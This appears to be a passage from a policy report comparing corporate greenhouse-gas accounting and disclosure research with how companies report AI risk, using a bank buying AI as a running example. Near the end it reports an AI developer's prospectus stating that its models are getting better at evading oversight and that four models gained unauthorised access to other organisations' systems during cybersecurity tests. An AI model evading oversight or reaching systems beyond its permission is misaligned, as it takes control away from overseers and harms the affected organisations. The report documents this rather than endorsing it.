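The Protocol has had a consequential method for individual projects since 2005. Companies could publish the results separately from their inventories (their yearly totals under the three scopes), but few did, partly because the Protocol gave them no set format. In July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced plans for companies to publish three separate statements. The first would cover emissions from their operations and value chains. The second would cover purchases such as certificates for low-carbon goods, and the third would use consequential methods to estimate the effects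 of the company's actions and investments. The third statement would let the manufacturer report the 1,000 tonnes and the 8,000 tonnes separately.

How to count emissions from purchased electricity is also disputed. The Protocol has two methods for calculating these Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions rate of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the contracts and certificates a company has bought. Under the market-based method, a factory on a coal-heavy grid can buy certificates from a distant wind farm and report close to zero Scope 2 emissions. If the wind farm would have run anyway, the purchase lowers the factory's reported emissions without reducing the amount released into the atmosphere.

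When the Protocol consulted on changes to its Scope 2 rules, it received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and respondents disagreed about how to count purchases of renewable energy. Worland (2026) writes in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard About* that open conversations with chief executives can turn into "guarded talking points" when carbon accounting comes up.

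### The E-liability proposal

Accounting professors Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna want to end the double counting. Their *Accounting for Climate Change* (2021) calls Scope 3 the "fatal flaw" in the Protocol's reporting. They argue that a company with many layers of suppliers and customers has almost no chance of estimating its Scope 3 emissions reliably.

Under their alternative, called E-liability or E-ledgers, emissions pass from seller to buyer along with the goods, much as costs do in ordinary accounting. Trellis' *Meet the Oxford professor who wants to tear down Scope 3 accounting* follows a steel car part through the system. With invented numbers, it works like this:

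1. A mine emits 20,000 tonnes in a year and sells a tenth of its ore to a steelmaker. It removes 2,000 tonnes from its ledger and passes them to the steelmaker.
2. The steelmaker emits 8,000 tonnes while turning the ore into steel, so it now holds 10,000 tonnes. It sells 1% of the steel to a parts maker and passes on 100 tonnes.
3. The parts maker emits another 20 tonnes and passes 120 tonnes to the carmaker with the finished parts.

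Each company measures only its own emissions, and each tonne is recorded in one ledger at a time. The carmaker can compare two parts using figures from their actual suppliers. Companies have tried the system for cement, tyres and even security services in Afghanistan, and BMW has tested how a large company could help small suppliers take part.

WRI's main objection is that companies would no longer track the emissions their products cause after a sale. For oil and gas companies, burning the fuel they sell typically accounts for 90% of total emissions. Under the original proposal, an oil company would pass on the emissions from producing its petrol but never record those from burning it. The liability would end up with drivers, who don't keep carbon ledgers. Kaplan and Ramanna later added rules for disclosing emissions from some consumer products. WRI says these rules still leave out fuel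 and equipment sold to other businesses, and require figures per product rather than totals.

The system also needs almost every supplier to take part. Michael Gillenwater, an adviser to the Protocol, told readers of an earlier critique that the system was "brittle" because each company depends on all those upstream of it. In one pilot, a tyre company covered only four of its 200 raw materials and still had to use estimates. A large company can have up to 100,000 suppliers, and without a law, many would have little reason to join.

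WRI helped create the Protocol, so it is not a neutral judge. But Brander and Gatzweiler (2024) make a similar criticism in *A commentary on E-liability*. They conclude that much of the method is not new and that the new parts lose useful information about downstream emissions.

In October 2025, nineteen firms in energy, finance and logistics launched a coalition called Carbon Measures to promote ledger-based accounting, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Carbon Measures Coalition Signals Growing Momentum for Ledger-Based Carbon Accounting* (2025). NewClimate Institute's *Why Scope 3 emissions accounting matters* warns that ledgers could let companies disown most of their emissions, and points to ExxonMobil's public criticism of the Protocol. The coalition has said it wants to complement the existing system, not replace it. In November 2026, Carbon Measures (2026) announced its first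 single-country pilot, in Singapore.

A ledger works much better than Scope 3 if a government wants to tax each tonne once or charge importers for the carbon in foreign steel. But investors who want to know whether an oil company depends on customers burning more oil need Scope 3's downstream figures, which a ledger leaves out.

### How far do the figures diverge?

Kaplan and Ramanna are right that Scope 3 figures are unreliable. Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) notes that two companies in the same sector can report different totals despite similar operations. Investors who buy data from specialist providers face the same problem. CSRHub's *Scope 1, 2, and 3 Carbon Measurements Show Big Variations* reports wide differences between data sources in all three scopes. CSRHub has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells ratings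 that combine many sources.

Such differences can arise without any arithmetic error. In the call-centre example, a data provider that applies industry averages to spending would estimate 500 tonnes, while one that copies the bank's supplier-specific figure would report 300.

Missing categories can produce much larger gaps. If an oil company leaves out emissions from the use of its products and a data provider adds an estimate of them, the provider's figure for the company's total emissions could be ten times the company's own. A database could still list both figures under the same heading.

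Changes in reported emissions over time can mislead too. If the bank switches from the spend-based method to the supplier-specific one, its figure for the call centre falls by 40%, although the call centre hasn't changed. Rough figures can still show a company where most of its emissions come from, but they are much less useful for ranking companies or judging whether one has met its target.

The Protocol's working group on Scope 3 has drafted several changes that would help. Companies would have to cover at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. They would also have to show how much of each category's total comes from each type of data, a proposal that won 80% support in the working group. Readers could then see when a reported fall in emissions came from a new calculation method. However, the draft may let companies label some or all of their figures "unclassified", which would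 make the disclosure much less useful. Another change would stop a company from calculating its emissions as a share of a supplier's overall total when that supplier has very different lines of business, such as call centres and lorries.

The working group also wants to add a mostly optional sixteenth category for activities that a company earns fees from but never buys, sells or owns, such as insurance, underwriting and the licensing of a brand or technology. The proposal shows that the boundary of Scope 3 is partly a matter of choice and can change as business models do.

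These rules are not final. The GHG Protocol and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) plan to merge their corporate standards into one. They expect to publish a draft for consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and the finished standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. The GHG Protocol attributes this new timetable to the partnership with ISO. Until then, the main corporate standard is the 2004 edition.

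### Why the method works at all

These arguments are about who should count a tonne of emissions; everyone accepts the tonne as the unit. Value-chain accounting depends on five features of greenhouse gas emissions, and a similar method for AI risk would need an equivalent of each.

- There is a common unit. Carbon dioxide equivalent lets a company add the methane from its waste to the carbon dioxide from its lorries. The conversion involves a judgement about how many years of warming to count, but companies can all use the same conversion table.
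- Emissions add up. A tonne from a bank and a tonne from a cement works make two tonnes, because carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and has much the same effect wherever it came from. The bank's tonne doesn't become more or less dangerous because of what the cement works does that day.
- Harm is roughly proportional to emissions. The planet warms by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The damage grows faster than the temperature, but any one company's addition is so small that twice the tonnes will do almost exactly twice the harm. The company doesn't need to know whether its emissions will push the world over some threshold.
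- Companies can observe the activity. They have fuel bills, electricity meters, invoices and records of flights, and an auditor can check them.
- Average factors are good enough to use. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide, whoever burns it. The factors for services are much rougher, but they rest on measurements of past emissions. The estimates for the call centre ranged from 300 to 500 tonnes, which is close enough to show that it matters far less than the bank's loans. If they had ranged from one tonne to a million, the bank would have learned almost nothing from the calculation.

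## Did climate reporting change what companies did?

Companies generally cut their own emissions after governments made them report those emissions. The best-known studies found cuts of about 7 or 8%. In Britain, the cuts faded after about two years. Some of the emissions seem to have moved to suppliers, or to sites that did not have to report.

### The British rule of 2013

In 2013 the UK began requiring companies incorporated there and listed on a major stock exchange to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. The rule didn't cover Scope 3 emissions or require companies to cut emissions.

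Emissions were changing across Europe for other reasons, so simply comparing British companies before and after the rule would be misleading. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among companies that a rule covers with the change among similar companies that it doesn't.

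Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 83 at companies that must report, and from 100 to 90 at similar companies that don't have to. Without the rule, the reporting companies would probably have reached about 90 too, so the estimated effect is the drop from 90 to 83, or about 8%. This estimate is right only if emissions in both groups would have followed the same path without the rule. Researchers can check whether the paths matched before the rule took effect, but they can't observe whether the paths would have kept matching without it.

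The study covers 24 British companies and 104 from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018, mostly manufacturers. It measures only Scope 1 emissions, using the EU carbon market's register, which holds independently verified figures for each large industrial site. After the rule, the British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others'. Their emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so they had not simply produced less. Their gross margins did not measurably change.

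It is surprising that the rule had any effect, because the register was already public. Anyone could have added up the figures for a company's sites, and more than two-thirds of the British companies already answered CDP's questionnaire. For these companies, the rule mainly added a single total to the annual report, where the board had to approve it.

But 24 companies is a small sample, and the estimate depends on how researchers choose the sample. Downar and colleagues put the effect at 14–18% in an earlier version of the paper. The published estimate ranges from about 5% to 10% when the comparison period before the rule is shorter. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found a cut of about 16% from the same rule, but used companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates instead of verified figures.

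The British companies' emissions dropped at once and stayed lower for about two years. Then the gap with other European companies closed. Saeri and colleagues cite the 8% figure as evidence that companies change their behaviour once reporting becomes compulsory, but this study is evidence only of a temporary change.

The effect on the climate may have been smaller still, because all the sites in the study belonged to a carbon market with a cap on total emissions. When one company needs fewer permits, another can use the spare ones.

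### The American programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required large industrial sites to measure and report their emissions since 2010, but did not publish the first figures until January 2012. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American sites with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions for years. After the EPA released its data, emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian sites. The two years of private reporting before the release had no detectable effect, but this result is less certain because nobody had measured most sites' emissions before 2010 and Tomar had to estimate them.

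The study leaves out power plants, which already faced detailed reporting rules. Yang, Muller and Liang studied them separately in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. The programme covers plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and these plants cut their emission rates by 7%. But the researchers found no reduction across whole companies, because companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants had moved emissions to the exempt ones. Emissions at some small exempt plants rose by at least 25%, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021).

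An electricity company can lower its published figure without building anything, by running its large plant for fewer hours and its small plant for more. Customers get the same amount of power, and total emissions could even rise if the small plant is less efficient.

The EPA has proposed a rule that would effectively abolish the programme. EDGI's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Data Identifies Top Polluters* (2026) warns that the agency would stop or severely delay collecting data from more than 8,000 sites.

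### Results from other countries

*Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (Tan, Luo and Su, 2026), the broadest recent study, gives a similar figure. It matched reporting rules from 45 countries between 2000 and 2023 with 45,547 yearly observations of companies, and found that the rules reduced emission intensity, meaning emissions relative to a company's size or output, by 7.5%. A growing company can lower its intensity and still emit more in total.

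Rules worked better when governments rather than stock exchanges issued them and when companies could not opt out by explaining why. They also worked better when they dealt specifically with greenhouse gases, stated clearly which emissions to count and targeted particular industries. The UK rule met most of these conditions, but it applied to listed companies in every industry.

For comparison, OECD's *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, a review of studies of all kinds of climate policy, found a median effect of about 5% a year relative to having no policy. Requiring companies to report their emissions is unlikely to work as well as taxing or capping them. Part of the measured effect of reporting may come from other policies introduced at about the same time, and studies that find an effect are also easier to publish.

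### Did emissions move to suppliers?

A company that must report only Scopes 1 and 2 can lower its reported emissions by closing a furnace and buying the same parts from a supplier. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) compared 321 companies under the British rule with 522 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies' Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell, but emissions from the goods and services they bought rose by 4.3% relative to the comparison companies, and their total emissions hardly changed.

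A small percentage rise in suppliers' emissions can cancel a larger percentage cut in the company's own. The table applies the 8% and 4.3% figures to an invented furniture maker.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker's own emissions | 1,000 tonnes | 920 tonnes |
| Suppliers' emissions for its materials | 2,000 tonnes | 2,086 tonnes |
| Total | 3,000 tonnes | 3,006 tonnes |

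Fewer than 6% of the companies in the study published Scope 3 figures, so the researchers relied mostly on a data provider's estimates. They checked the result against the direct emissions of suppliers that were also listed companies. Foreign suppliers of the British companies emitted more after the rule, while foreign suppliers of the comparison companies did not. British suppliers, which also had to report, emitted less. Faulty Scope 3 estimates seem unlikely to produce that pattern.

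Other studies had different results. Jouvenot and Krueger found no change in Scope 3 under the same British rule, perhaps because their sample included only companies that had already reported voluntarily. Tan and colleagues found that Scope 3 emissions fell along with Scopes 1 and 2. CUHK Business School in Hong Kong describes a study in which strong reporting rules discouraged companies that disclosed their emissions from shifting more emissions to suppliers. In the American programme, Tomar found the largest cuts in industries such as cement, which can't easily move production abroad.

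*Scope 3 Emissions* (2024), a set of discussion slides on Deng and colleagues' paper, calls for more evidence of how the shift happened and how it affected emissions across a whole industry or country. These questions remain open. The evidence from American power plants is stronger, because the researchers could compare plants that reported with exempt plants under the same owner.

Still, the main practical argument for counting Scope 3 is that companies might otherwise shift emissions to their suppliers. If the furniture maker had to publish all 3,006 tonnes, it would gain nothing by moving 80 of them to a supplier.

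### Does reporting Scope 3 reduce it?

The direct evidence is limited. *Corporate Disclosures for Green Supply Chains* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed suppliers of large American customers between 2004 and 2019. A supplier's emissions fell by 6.4% after a major customer began to publish Scope 3 figures, but did not fall when a customer began to publish only Scope 1 or 2 figures. The effect was larger for suppliers that emitted more or depended more on the customer, as one would expect if customers' wishes influenced suppliers.

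These customers chose to report, however. A company that volunteers its Scope 3 emissions may also be pressing its suppliers in private, and Cho and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule this out. Two other studies have a similar limit:

- Deng (2025), in *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains*, found that suppliers' direct emissions fell after their customers joined a CDP programme that asks suppliers for emissions data.
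- Beck and Pedraza (2026), in *Deep and Shallow Decarbonization in Supply Chains*, studied customers that adopted independently validated climate targets. Their high-emission suppliers cut emission intensity, but some other suppliers responded only symbolically.

All three studies suggest that a determined customer can influence its suppliers. They do not show that a law would have the same effect on companies that would prefer not to report.

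*Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* (Carter, Lee and Yu, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a law. In March 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, asked for views on climate disclosure. Larger companies could expect that they would have to report Scope 3 emissions, but the proposal that followed exempted smaller ones. Customs records for 2,189 companies show that the larger ones then reduced their imports relative to the smaller ones, especially from more polluting countries.

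The pandemic and new tariffs disrupted trade in the same years. But imports from the companies' own foreign subsidiaries faced the same disruption and did not fall. A subsidiary's emissions count under Scope 1, so a Scope 3 rule gave companies no new reason to avoid those imports.

Many companies had adjusted to a Scope 3 requirement that the SEC dropped from its final rule in 2024. The study also measures imports, not emissions across the whole value chain. If a company moves production from a foreign supplier to its own factory at home, the emissions move from Scope 3 to Scope 1, but total emissions fall only if the new factory is cleaner than the old supplier.

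### Why did companies respond?

Tomar found that emissions fell only after the EPA published the figures, which suggests that measurement alone is not enough. Publication let companies compare themselves with their rivals. A cement plant's manager often knows roughly how much cement a nearby competitor makes. Once the competitor's emissions are public too, the manager can work out whether the competitor burns less fuel per tonne.

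Several of Tomar's findings fit this explanation. The spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20–31%. Sites that the data showed were dirtier than their peers made larger cuts, and so did sites whose owners often looked up rivals' financial filings. When Tomar ranked the sites using newer data that managers could not yet have seen, the ranking did not predict which sites would cut emissions.

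Expected regulation also seems to have mattered. The American programme's main purpose was to collect data for future climate rules, possibly including a carbon price. Sites made larger cuts where their state's senators favoured climate action. The fall in imports that Carter and colleagues found is even clearer evidence, because it happened before any company had reported under the proposed rule.

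The evidence on whether investors pushed companies to cut emissions is mixed. Yang and colleagues found larger cuts at power plants with publicly traded owners, which suggests pressure from shareholders. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from capital markets, customers or the general public. The American data are hard for investors to use because they describe individual sites and leave out emissions abroad. The British rule gave shareholders a single total for each company, so shareholders may have played a larger part there. However, Downar and colleagues did not test which audience the companies had in mind.

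The British study also found smaller cuts at companies that had more sites, operated in more industries and produced a larger share of their emissions abroad. Head offices may find it harder to get distant managers to act on a number that appears only in the group's annual report.

### Selective reporting and greenwashing

Greenwashing means making a company look better for the environment than it is. Companies sometimes do this with outright falsehoods, but more often by leaving information out. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research that uses software to analyse company reports, describes several examples. Companies that announced support for the Task Force's climate framework did not disclose more afterwards. They tended to skip its sections on strategy and on metrics and targets, where readers could most easily hold them to account. Banks wrote little about fossil fuels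 despite large investments in the sector.

Companies that emit more tend to publish more about the climate. A long report may therefore reflect a company's need to defend itself, and a rule that rewarded companies for disclosing more would reward some of the heaviest emitters.

Even researchers struggle to identify which companies are greenwashing. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested two common scores of environmental disclosure and performance on large European companies in carbon-intensive industries, and found that the choice of score affects which companies appear to be doing it. Its emissions data cover only Scopes 1 and 2, so a company with clean factories but very dirty suppliers would still look good.

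*Scope for Divergence* (Ducoulombier, 2024) concludes that voluntary Scope 3 reports are sparse and incomplete, and often omit the most important categories. It still supports compulsory reporting, because the data are poor partly because companies can choose what to publish. But it warns legislators not to use companies' Scope 3 totals to steer investment, since this would give official support to comparisons that the figures do not justify.

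### What to expect where harm is harder to measure

The British and American rules had favourable conditions. Drawing on earlier work by Hombach and Sellhorn, Downar and colleagues say that a reporting rule needs precise standards and some enforcement to change behaviour. The information must also add to what people already know and matter to the company's value, and managers must have the power and a reason to improve the result.

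A bank that buys AI meets only some of these conditions. It can choose its supplier and decide how much to rely on one model, and outsiders know little about either choice. But there is no standard unit for its contribution to catastrophic risk, and that contribution barely affects the bank's value. Requiring every bank to report a single risk figure would probably not lead to cuts of 8%, and nobody could check whether it had.

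Such a rule could also do harm. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a theoretical paper, raises the concern that compulsory disclosure may weaken market discipline where measurement is unreliable. If two banks could get figures a thousand times apart by choosing different assumptions, investors who rewarded the lower figure would mostly be rewarding the choice of assumptions. A bank that included more routes to harm would look worse than a less careful one.

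Comparing banks with their peers could still work for things that banks can count, such as how many critical services would stop if one model failed. As with power plants, a reporting rule would need to define carefully what it covers. If it covered only models that a bank buys directly from a developer, the bank could get the same model through a software company and report nothing.

Some evidence supports asking companies to disclose their precautions instead of the size of the harm. A California law made companies disclose what they do to prevent abuses of workers at their suppliers, without requiring them to express forced labour as a number. A 2022 study by She found that companies then checked their suppliers more thoroughly, according to Cho and colleagues, and that the suppliers' human rights performance improved, according to Deng and colleagues. A bank could similarly disclose what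 safety evidence it asks for before it buys an AI model, although it would find that evidence much harder to judge than an inspector finds a factory.

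## What do companies say about AI risk today?

Most large companies publish little about AI risk, and what they publish mainly concerns threats to their own business. Very few mention the dangers that experts consider most severe, and almost none discuss whether their own use of AI adds to those dangers.

### How "Unmitigated?" counted the statements

The broadest evidence comes from Saeri and colleagues, who looked for any public statement in which a large company acknowledged a risk from AI. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. For each company, they collected the latest annual report, along with any sustainability reports, AI policies and other official documents that discussed AI risks, for a total of 539 documents.

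The researchers searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "machine learning" and "deepfake", and found about 7,000 passages. A language model compared each passage with the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 74 earlier lists. Human reviewers then checked the result for every company and every risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk more often than the coders agreed with one another.

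The standard for acknowledging a risk was low. A company met it by recognising, in a single sentence of one document, that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Even so, an estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. The average company in the top 100 acknowledged about three of the 24 risks, and the average company in the top 1,000 about one.

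### The risks that companies name

The table shows the five risks that the largest companies acknowledged most often, followed by five that they rarely or never acknowledged.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
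| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could enable mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or spreading copies of the system. A misaligned AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Multi-agent risks come from interactions between AI systems, for example when one system's failure causes others to fail. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race to build and release AI at the expense of safety, and "power centralization" means that AI concentrates power among those who control it. The 0.9% for competitive dynamics comes from a single company, which counts as nine companies in the weighted estimate.

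In a companion survey, AI risk experts placed dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and power centralization among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030. Across all the risks in that survey, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

Unlike other severe risks, weapons and cyberattacks are widely acknowledged. But the category ranges from malware to biological weapons. A bank that warns of AI-written malware attacking its own network counts the same as a company that warns of an engineered pandemic, so the 35% figure probably overstates how many companies discuss catastrophic risks.

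Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts had rated their sector as vulnerable to it. But companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk still did not mention it 77% of the time. Financial companies in the top 100 acknowledged 2.9 risks on average, compared with 7.1 in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications.

Among the 100 largest companies, the 13 developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged more risks than other companies, but with a similar skew. Eleven acknowledged discrimination and only two misalignment. Since 96 of the 100 deploy AI, the overall figures largely reflect deployers.

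### Limits of the count

A company's disclosures about a risk may not reflect how well it manages that risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one precaution, but they rarely said which risk it was meant to reduce. Saeri and colleagues emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and only 16 responded. The sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly listed at the time.

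Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the results, which are unflattering to large companies.

The coding did not record who each risk would harm or whether the company thought it was contributing to it. Discrimination, for example, mostly harms a company's customers and job applicants, although it can also lead to lawsuits. Still, none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk, and a company that admitted to helping fuel the race between developers would have been counted as doing so.

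### More mentions, little detail

AI has quickly become a common risk for companies to list in their annual reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

They also graded how much each passage told the reader:

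- **Boilerplate** could appear in almost any report, such as a warning that AI is changing fast and may affect the business.
- **Moderate** passages name a particular area, such as compliance with AI regulation, but do not explain how the harm would arise or what the company is doing about it.
- **Substantive** passages explain both. The example in the study is a company that allocates £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a set date.

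Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had mainly substantive passages on AI risk. Among reports that mentioned AI risk, the substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, so the amount of detail has grown only because more companies mention the subject. Even the model example of a substantive passage is about the company's own compliance.

The most common topics were competition (27.4% of all reports in 2025), cybersecurity (25.7%) and operational or technical failures (24.2%). Some companies mentioned wider problems, such as AI-generated misinformation (10.4%) and effects on workers (8.5%). None of the study's ten categories covers a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. When the researchers had a model label 96 passages without the fixed list, they found nothing outside the ten categories. The sample is small, but it suggests that companies rarely write about their contribution to catastrophic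 risk.

A company that reports competition as an AI risk is usually worried that its rivals will use AI better, and it may respond by adopting AI faster. More than a quarter of UK reports mention this worry. *Unmitigated?* uses "competitive dynamics" to mean something very different, the danger of everyone rushing, which none of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged.

The percentages for individual topics are rough. The model was good at spotting whether a passage mentioned an AI risk, but the categories it chose overlapped only about a third with those chosen by the one person who labelled the test passages. Jaworski and Sutton checked the model mainly on large companies' reports from 2023 and 2024. The overall rise is much more certain, and it also appears in the United States. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined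 more than 30,000 annual US filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, and many gave no details of what they were doing about them.

These documents focus on the company largely because companies write annual reports mainly for shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that AI increasingly appears in the largest American companies' filings under "Risk Factors", a heading for uncertainties that could hurt the company's performance, operations or reputation. The bank's first four register entries could all go under that heading. The fifth, the bank's own small addition to the risk of a catastrophe, has no natural place. It could go in a sustainability report or an AI policy, but Saeri and colleagues'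 search already covered both.

Annual reports are not much help with systemic risk either. To work out how many companies depend on the same AI supplier, an outsider would need to know which suppliers each company uses, but only 19.2% of the 2025 UK reports mentioned an AI supplier. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38, while 65 reports referred to a supplier without naming it.

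### Incidents that never reach the filings

Companies could also report harm that has already happened, but they almost never do so in their filings to investors. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States, then examined the companies' filings with the securities regulator in the year after each incident. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms drawn mostly from media reports.

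| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, if a chatbot had given a teenager dangerous advice, a passage about chatbots making factual errors would match the technology but not the type of harm.

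The researchers checked for missed disclosures by reading in full every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents. They found nothing that their keyword search had overlooked. The result also barely changed when they allowed companies two years instead of one to disclose an incident.

Most of the incidents that companies disclosed in their filings had financial or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving taxi business, Cruise. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 with limited harm, but these numbers are too small to tell whether severity affects disclosure.

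The companies did not necessarily break the law. They have to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, but most single incidents make no visible difference to the accounts of a company as large as Alphabet or Meta. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the sample. In most cases, the company had both developed and deployed the system. Only 14 incidents involved a company that had just deployed or operated it, so the study provides little evidence about banks and other ordinary buyers of AI.

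The UK reports give a similar result for a much wider range of companies. Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of the 9,821 reports they studied described incidents caused by AI. They think the number is low more because companies report incidents elsewhere than because incidents are rare.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

The AI developer Anthropic wrote at length about catastrophic risk in the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public in 2026. The section listing what could go wrong ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent document, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

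Anthropic says in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warns that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and that the models are getting better at evading oversight. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, the risk that none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged.

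But Anthropic mostly presents these dangers as risks to its own business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports the company's warning that if it cannot put adequate safety measures in place, the results could include safety incidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". The company also lists a serious accident involving another developer's model as a risk, because the public backlash could hurt Anthropic too.

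Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. This matters to shareholders because insurance would not repay their loss, and to everyone else because the victims might never be compensated.

A prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, so its focus on risks to investors is understandable and proper. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies therefore also need a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to others. In its statement, Anthropic would disclose who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests with the public's, and it already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.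 Chakravorti thinks those reports describe the company's efforts rather than their results.

Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms and uses it to identify what the prospectus omits. Most of the examples are harms that have already happened, such as a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagging people in the Netherlands. A statement based on past harms would be weaker on catastrophes, because there is no record of them.

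Anthropic's prospectus warns that the kind of technology it sells could endanger humanity. A bank that buys Anthropic's models could mention that warning in its annual report, but it could not tell from the prospectus how much its purchases add to the danger.

### What the reporting frameworks ask of deployers

Two recent frameworks give companies that use AI a way to report on it, but neither has a question about how much a company adds to wider AI risk.

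The Hiroshima AI Process framework began in February 2025 as a way for developers of advanced AI to show that they follow a voluntary G7 code of conduct. About two dozen organisations took part in the first round, and outside reviewers found their answers vague and hard to compare. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use it, mostly technology companies but also the Paris transport operator RATP and the online retailer Zalando.

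Version 2.0 replaces many open-ended questions with structured ones and covers AI agents and systemic risks. It also has space for organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But Saeri and colleagues point out that it has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which precaution addresses which risk. A bank could complete a report on its risk management process without naming any risk or describing how it contributes to one.

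Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (draft, July 2026) is meant to help companies report on AI under existing standards, none of which has a dedicated AI topic. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that works with companies, researchers and civil society groups on AI policy. The draft uses almost the same four headings as the climate task force's framework and covers both financial and impact materiality.

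Several of its questions suit companies that deploy AI well. A company should consider where AI risks are concentrated in its value chain, including its dependence on model providers. It should also consider which risks it can reduce itself, which need action by suppliers or governments, and what leverage it uses to get that action. The bank could answer by describing the safety evidence it requires before buying a model.

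The draft contains no question about a company's share of wider AI risk. But it defines impacts to include potential effects on society from a company's use of AI, and companies are asked to pay special attention to effects that arise through suppliers. It also mentions business relationships with implications for global security. A bank could choose to report under these headings that the fees it pays AI suppliers help fund more capable models.

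Most banks would have a good reason to leave out their contribution to AI risk. Partnership on AI tells companies to disclose only what is material, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. Each buyer's contribution might well be immaterial, even though the total could be very large. If every company may omit its own small contribution, their disclosures will miss any harm that consists entirely of such contributions.

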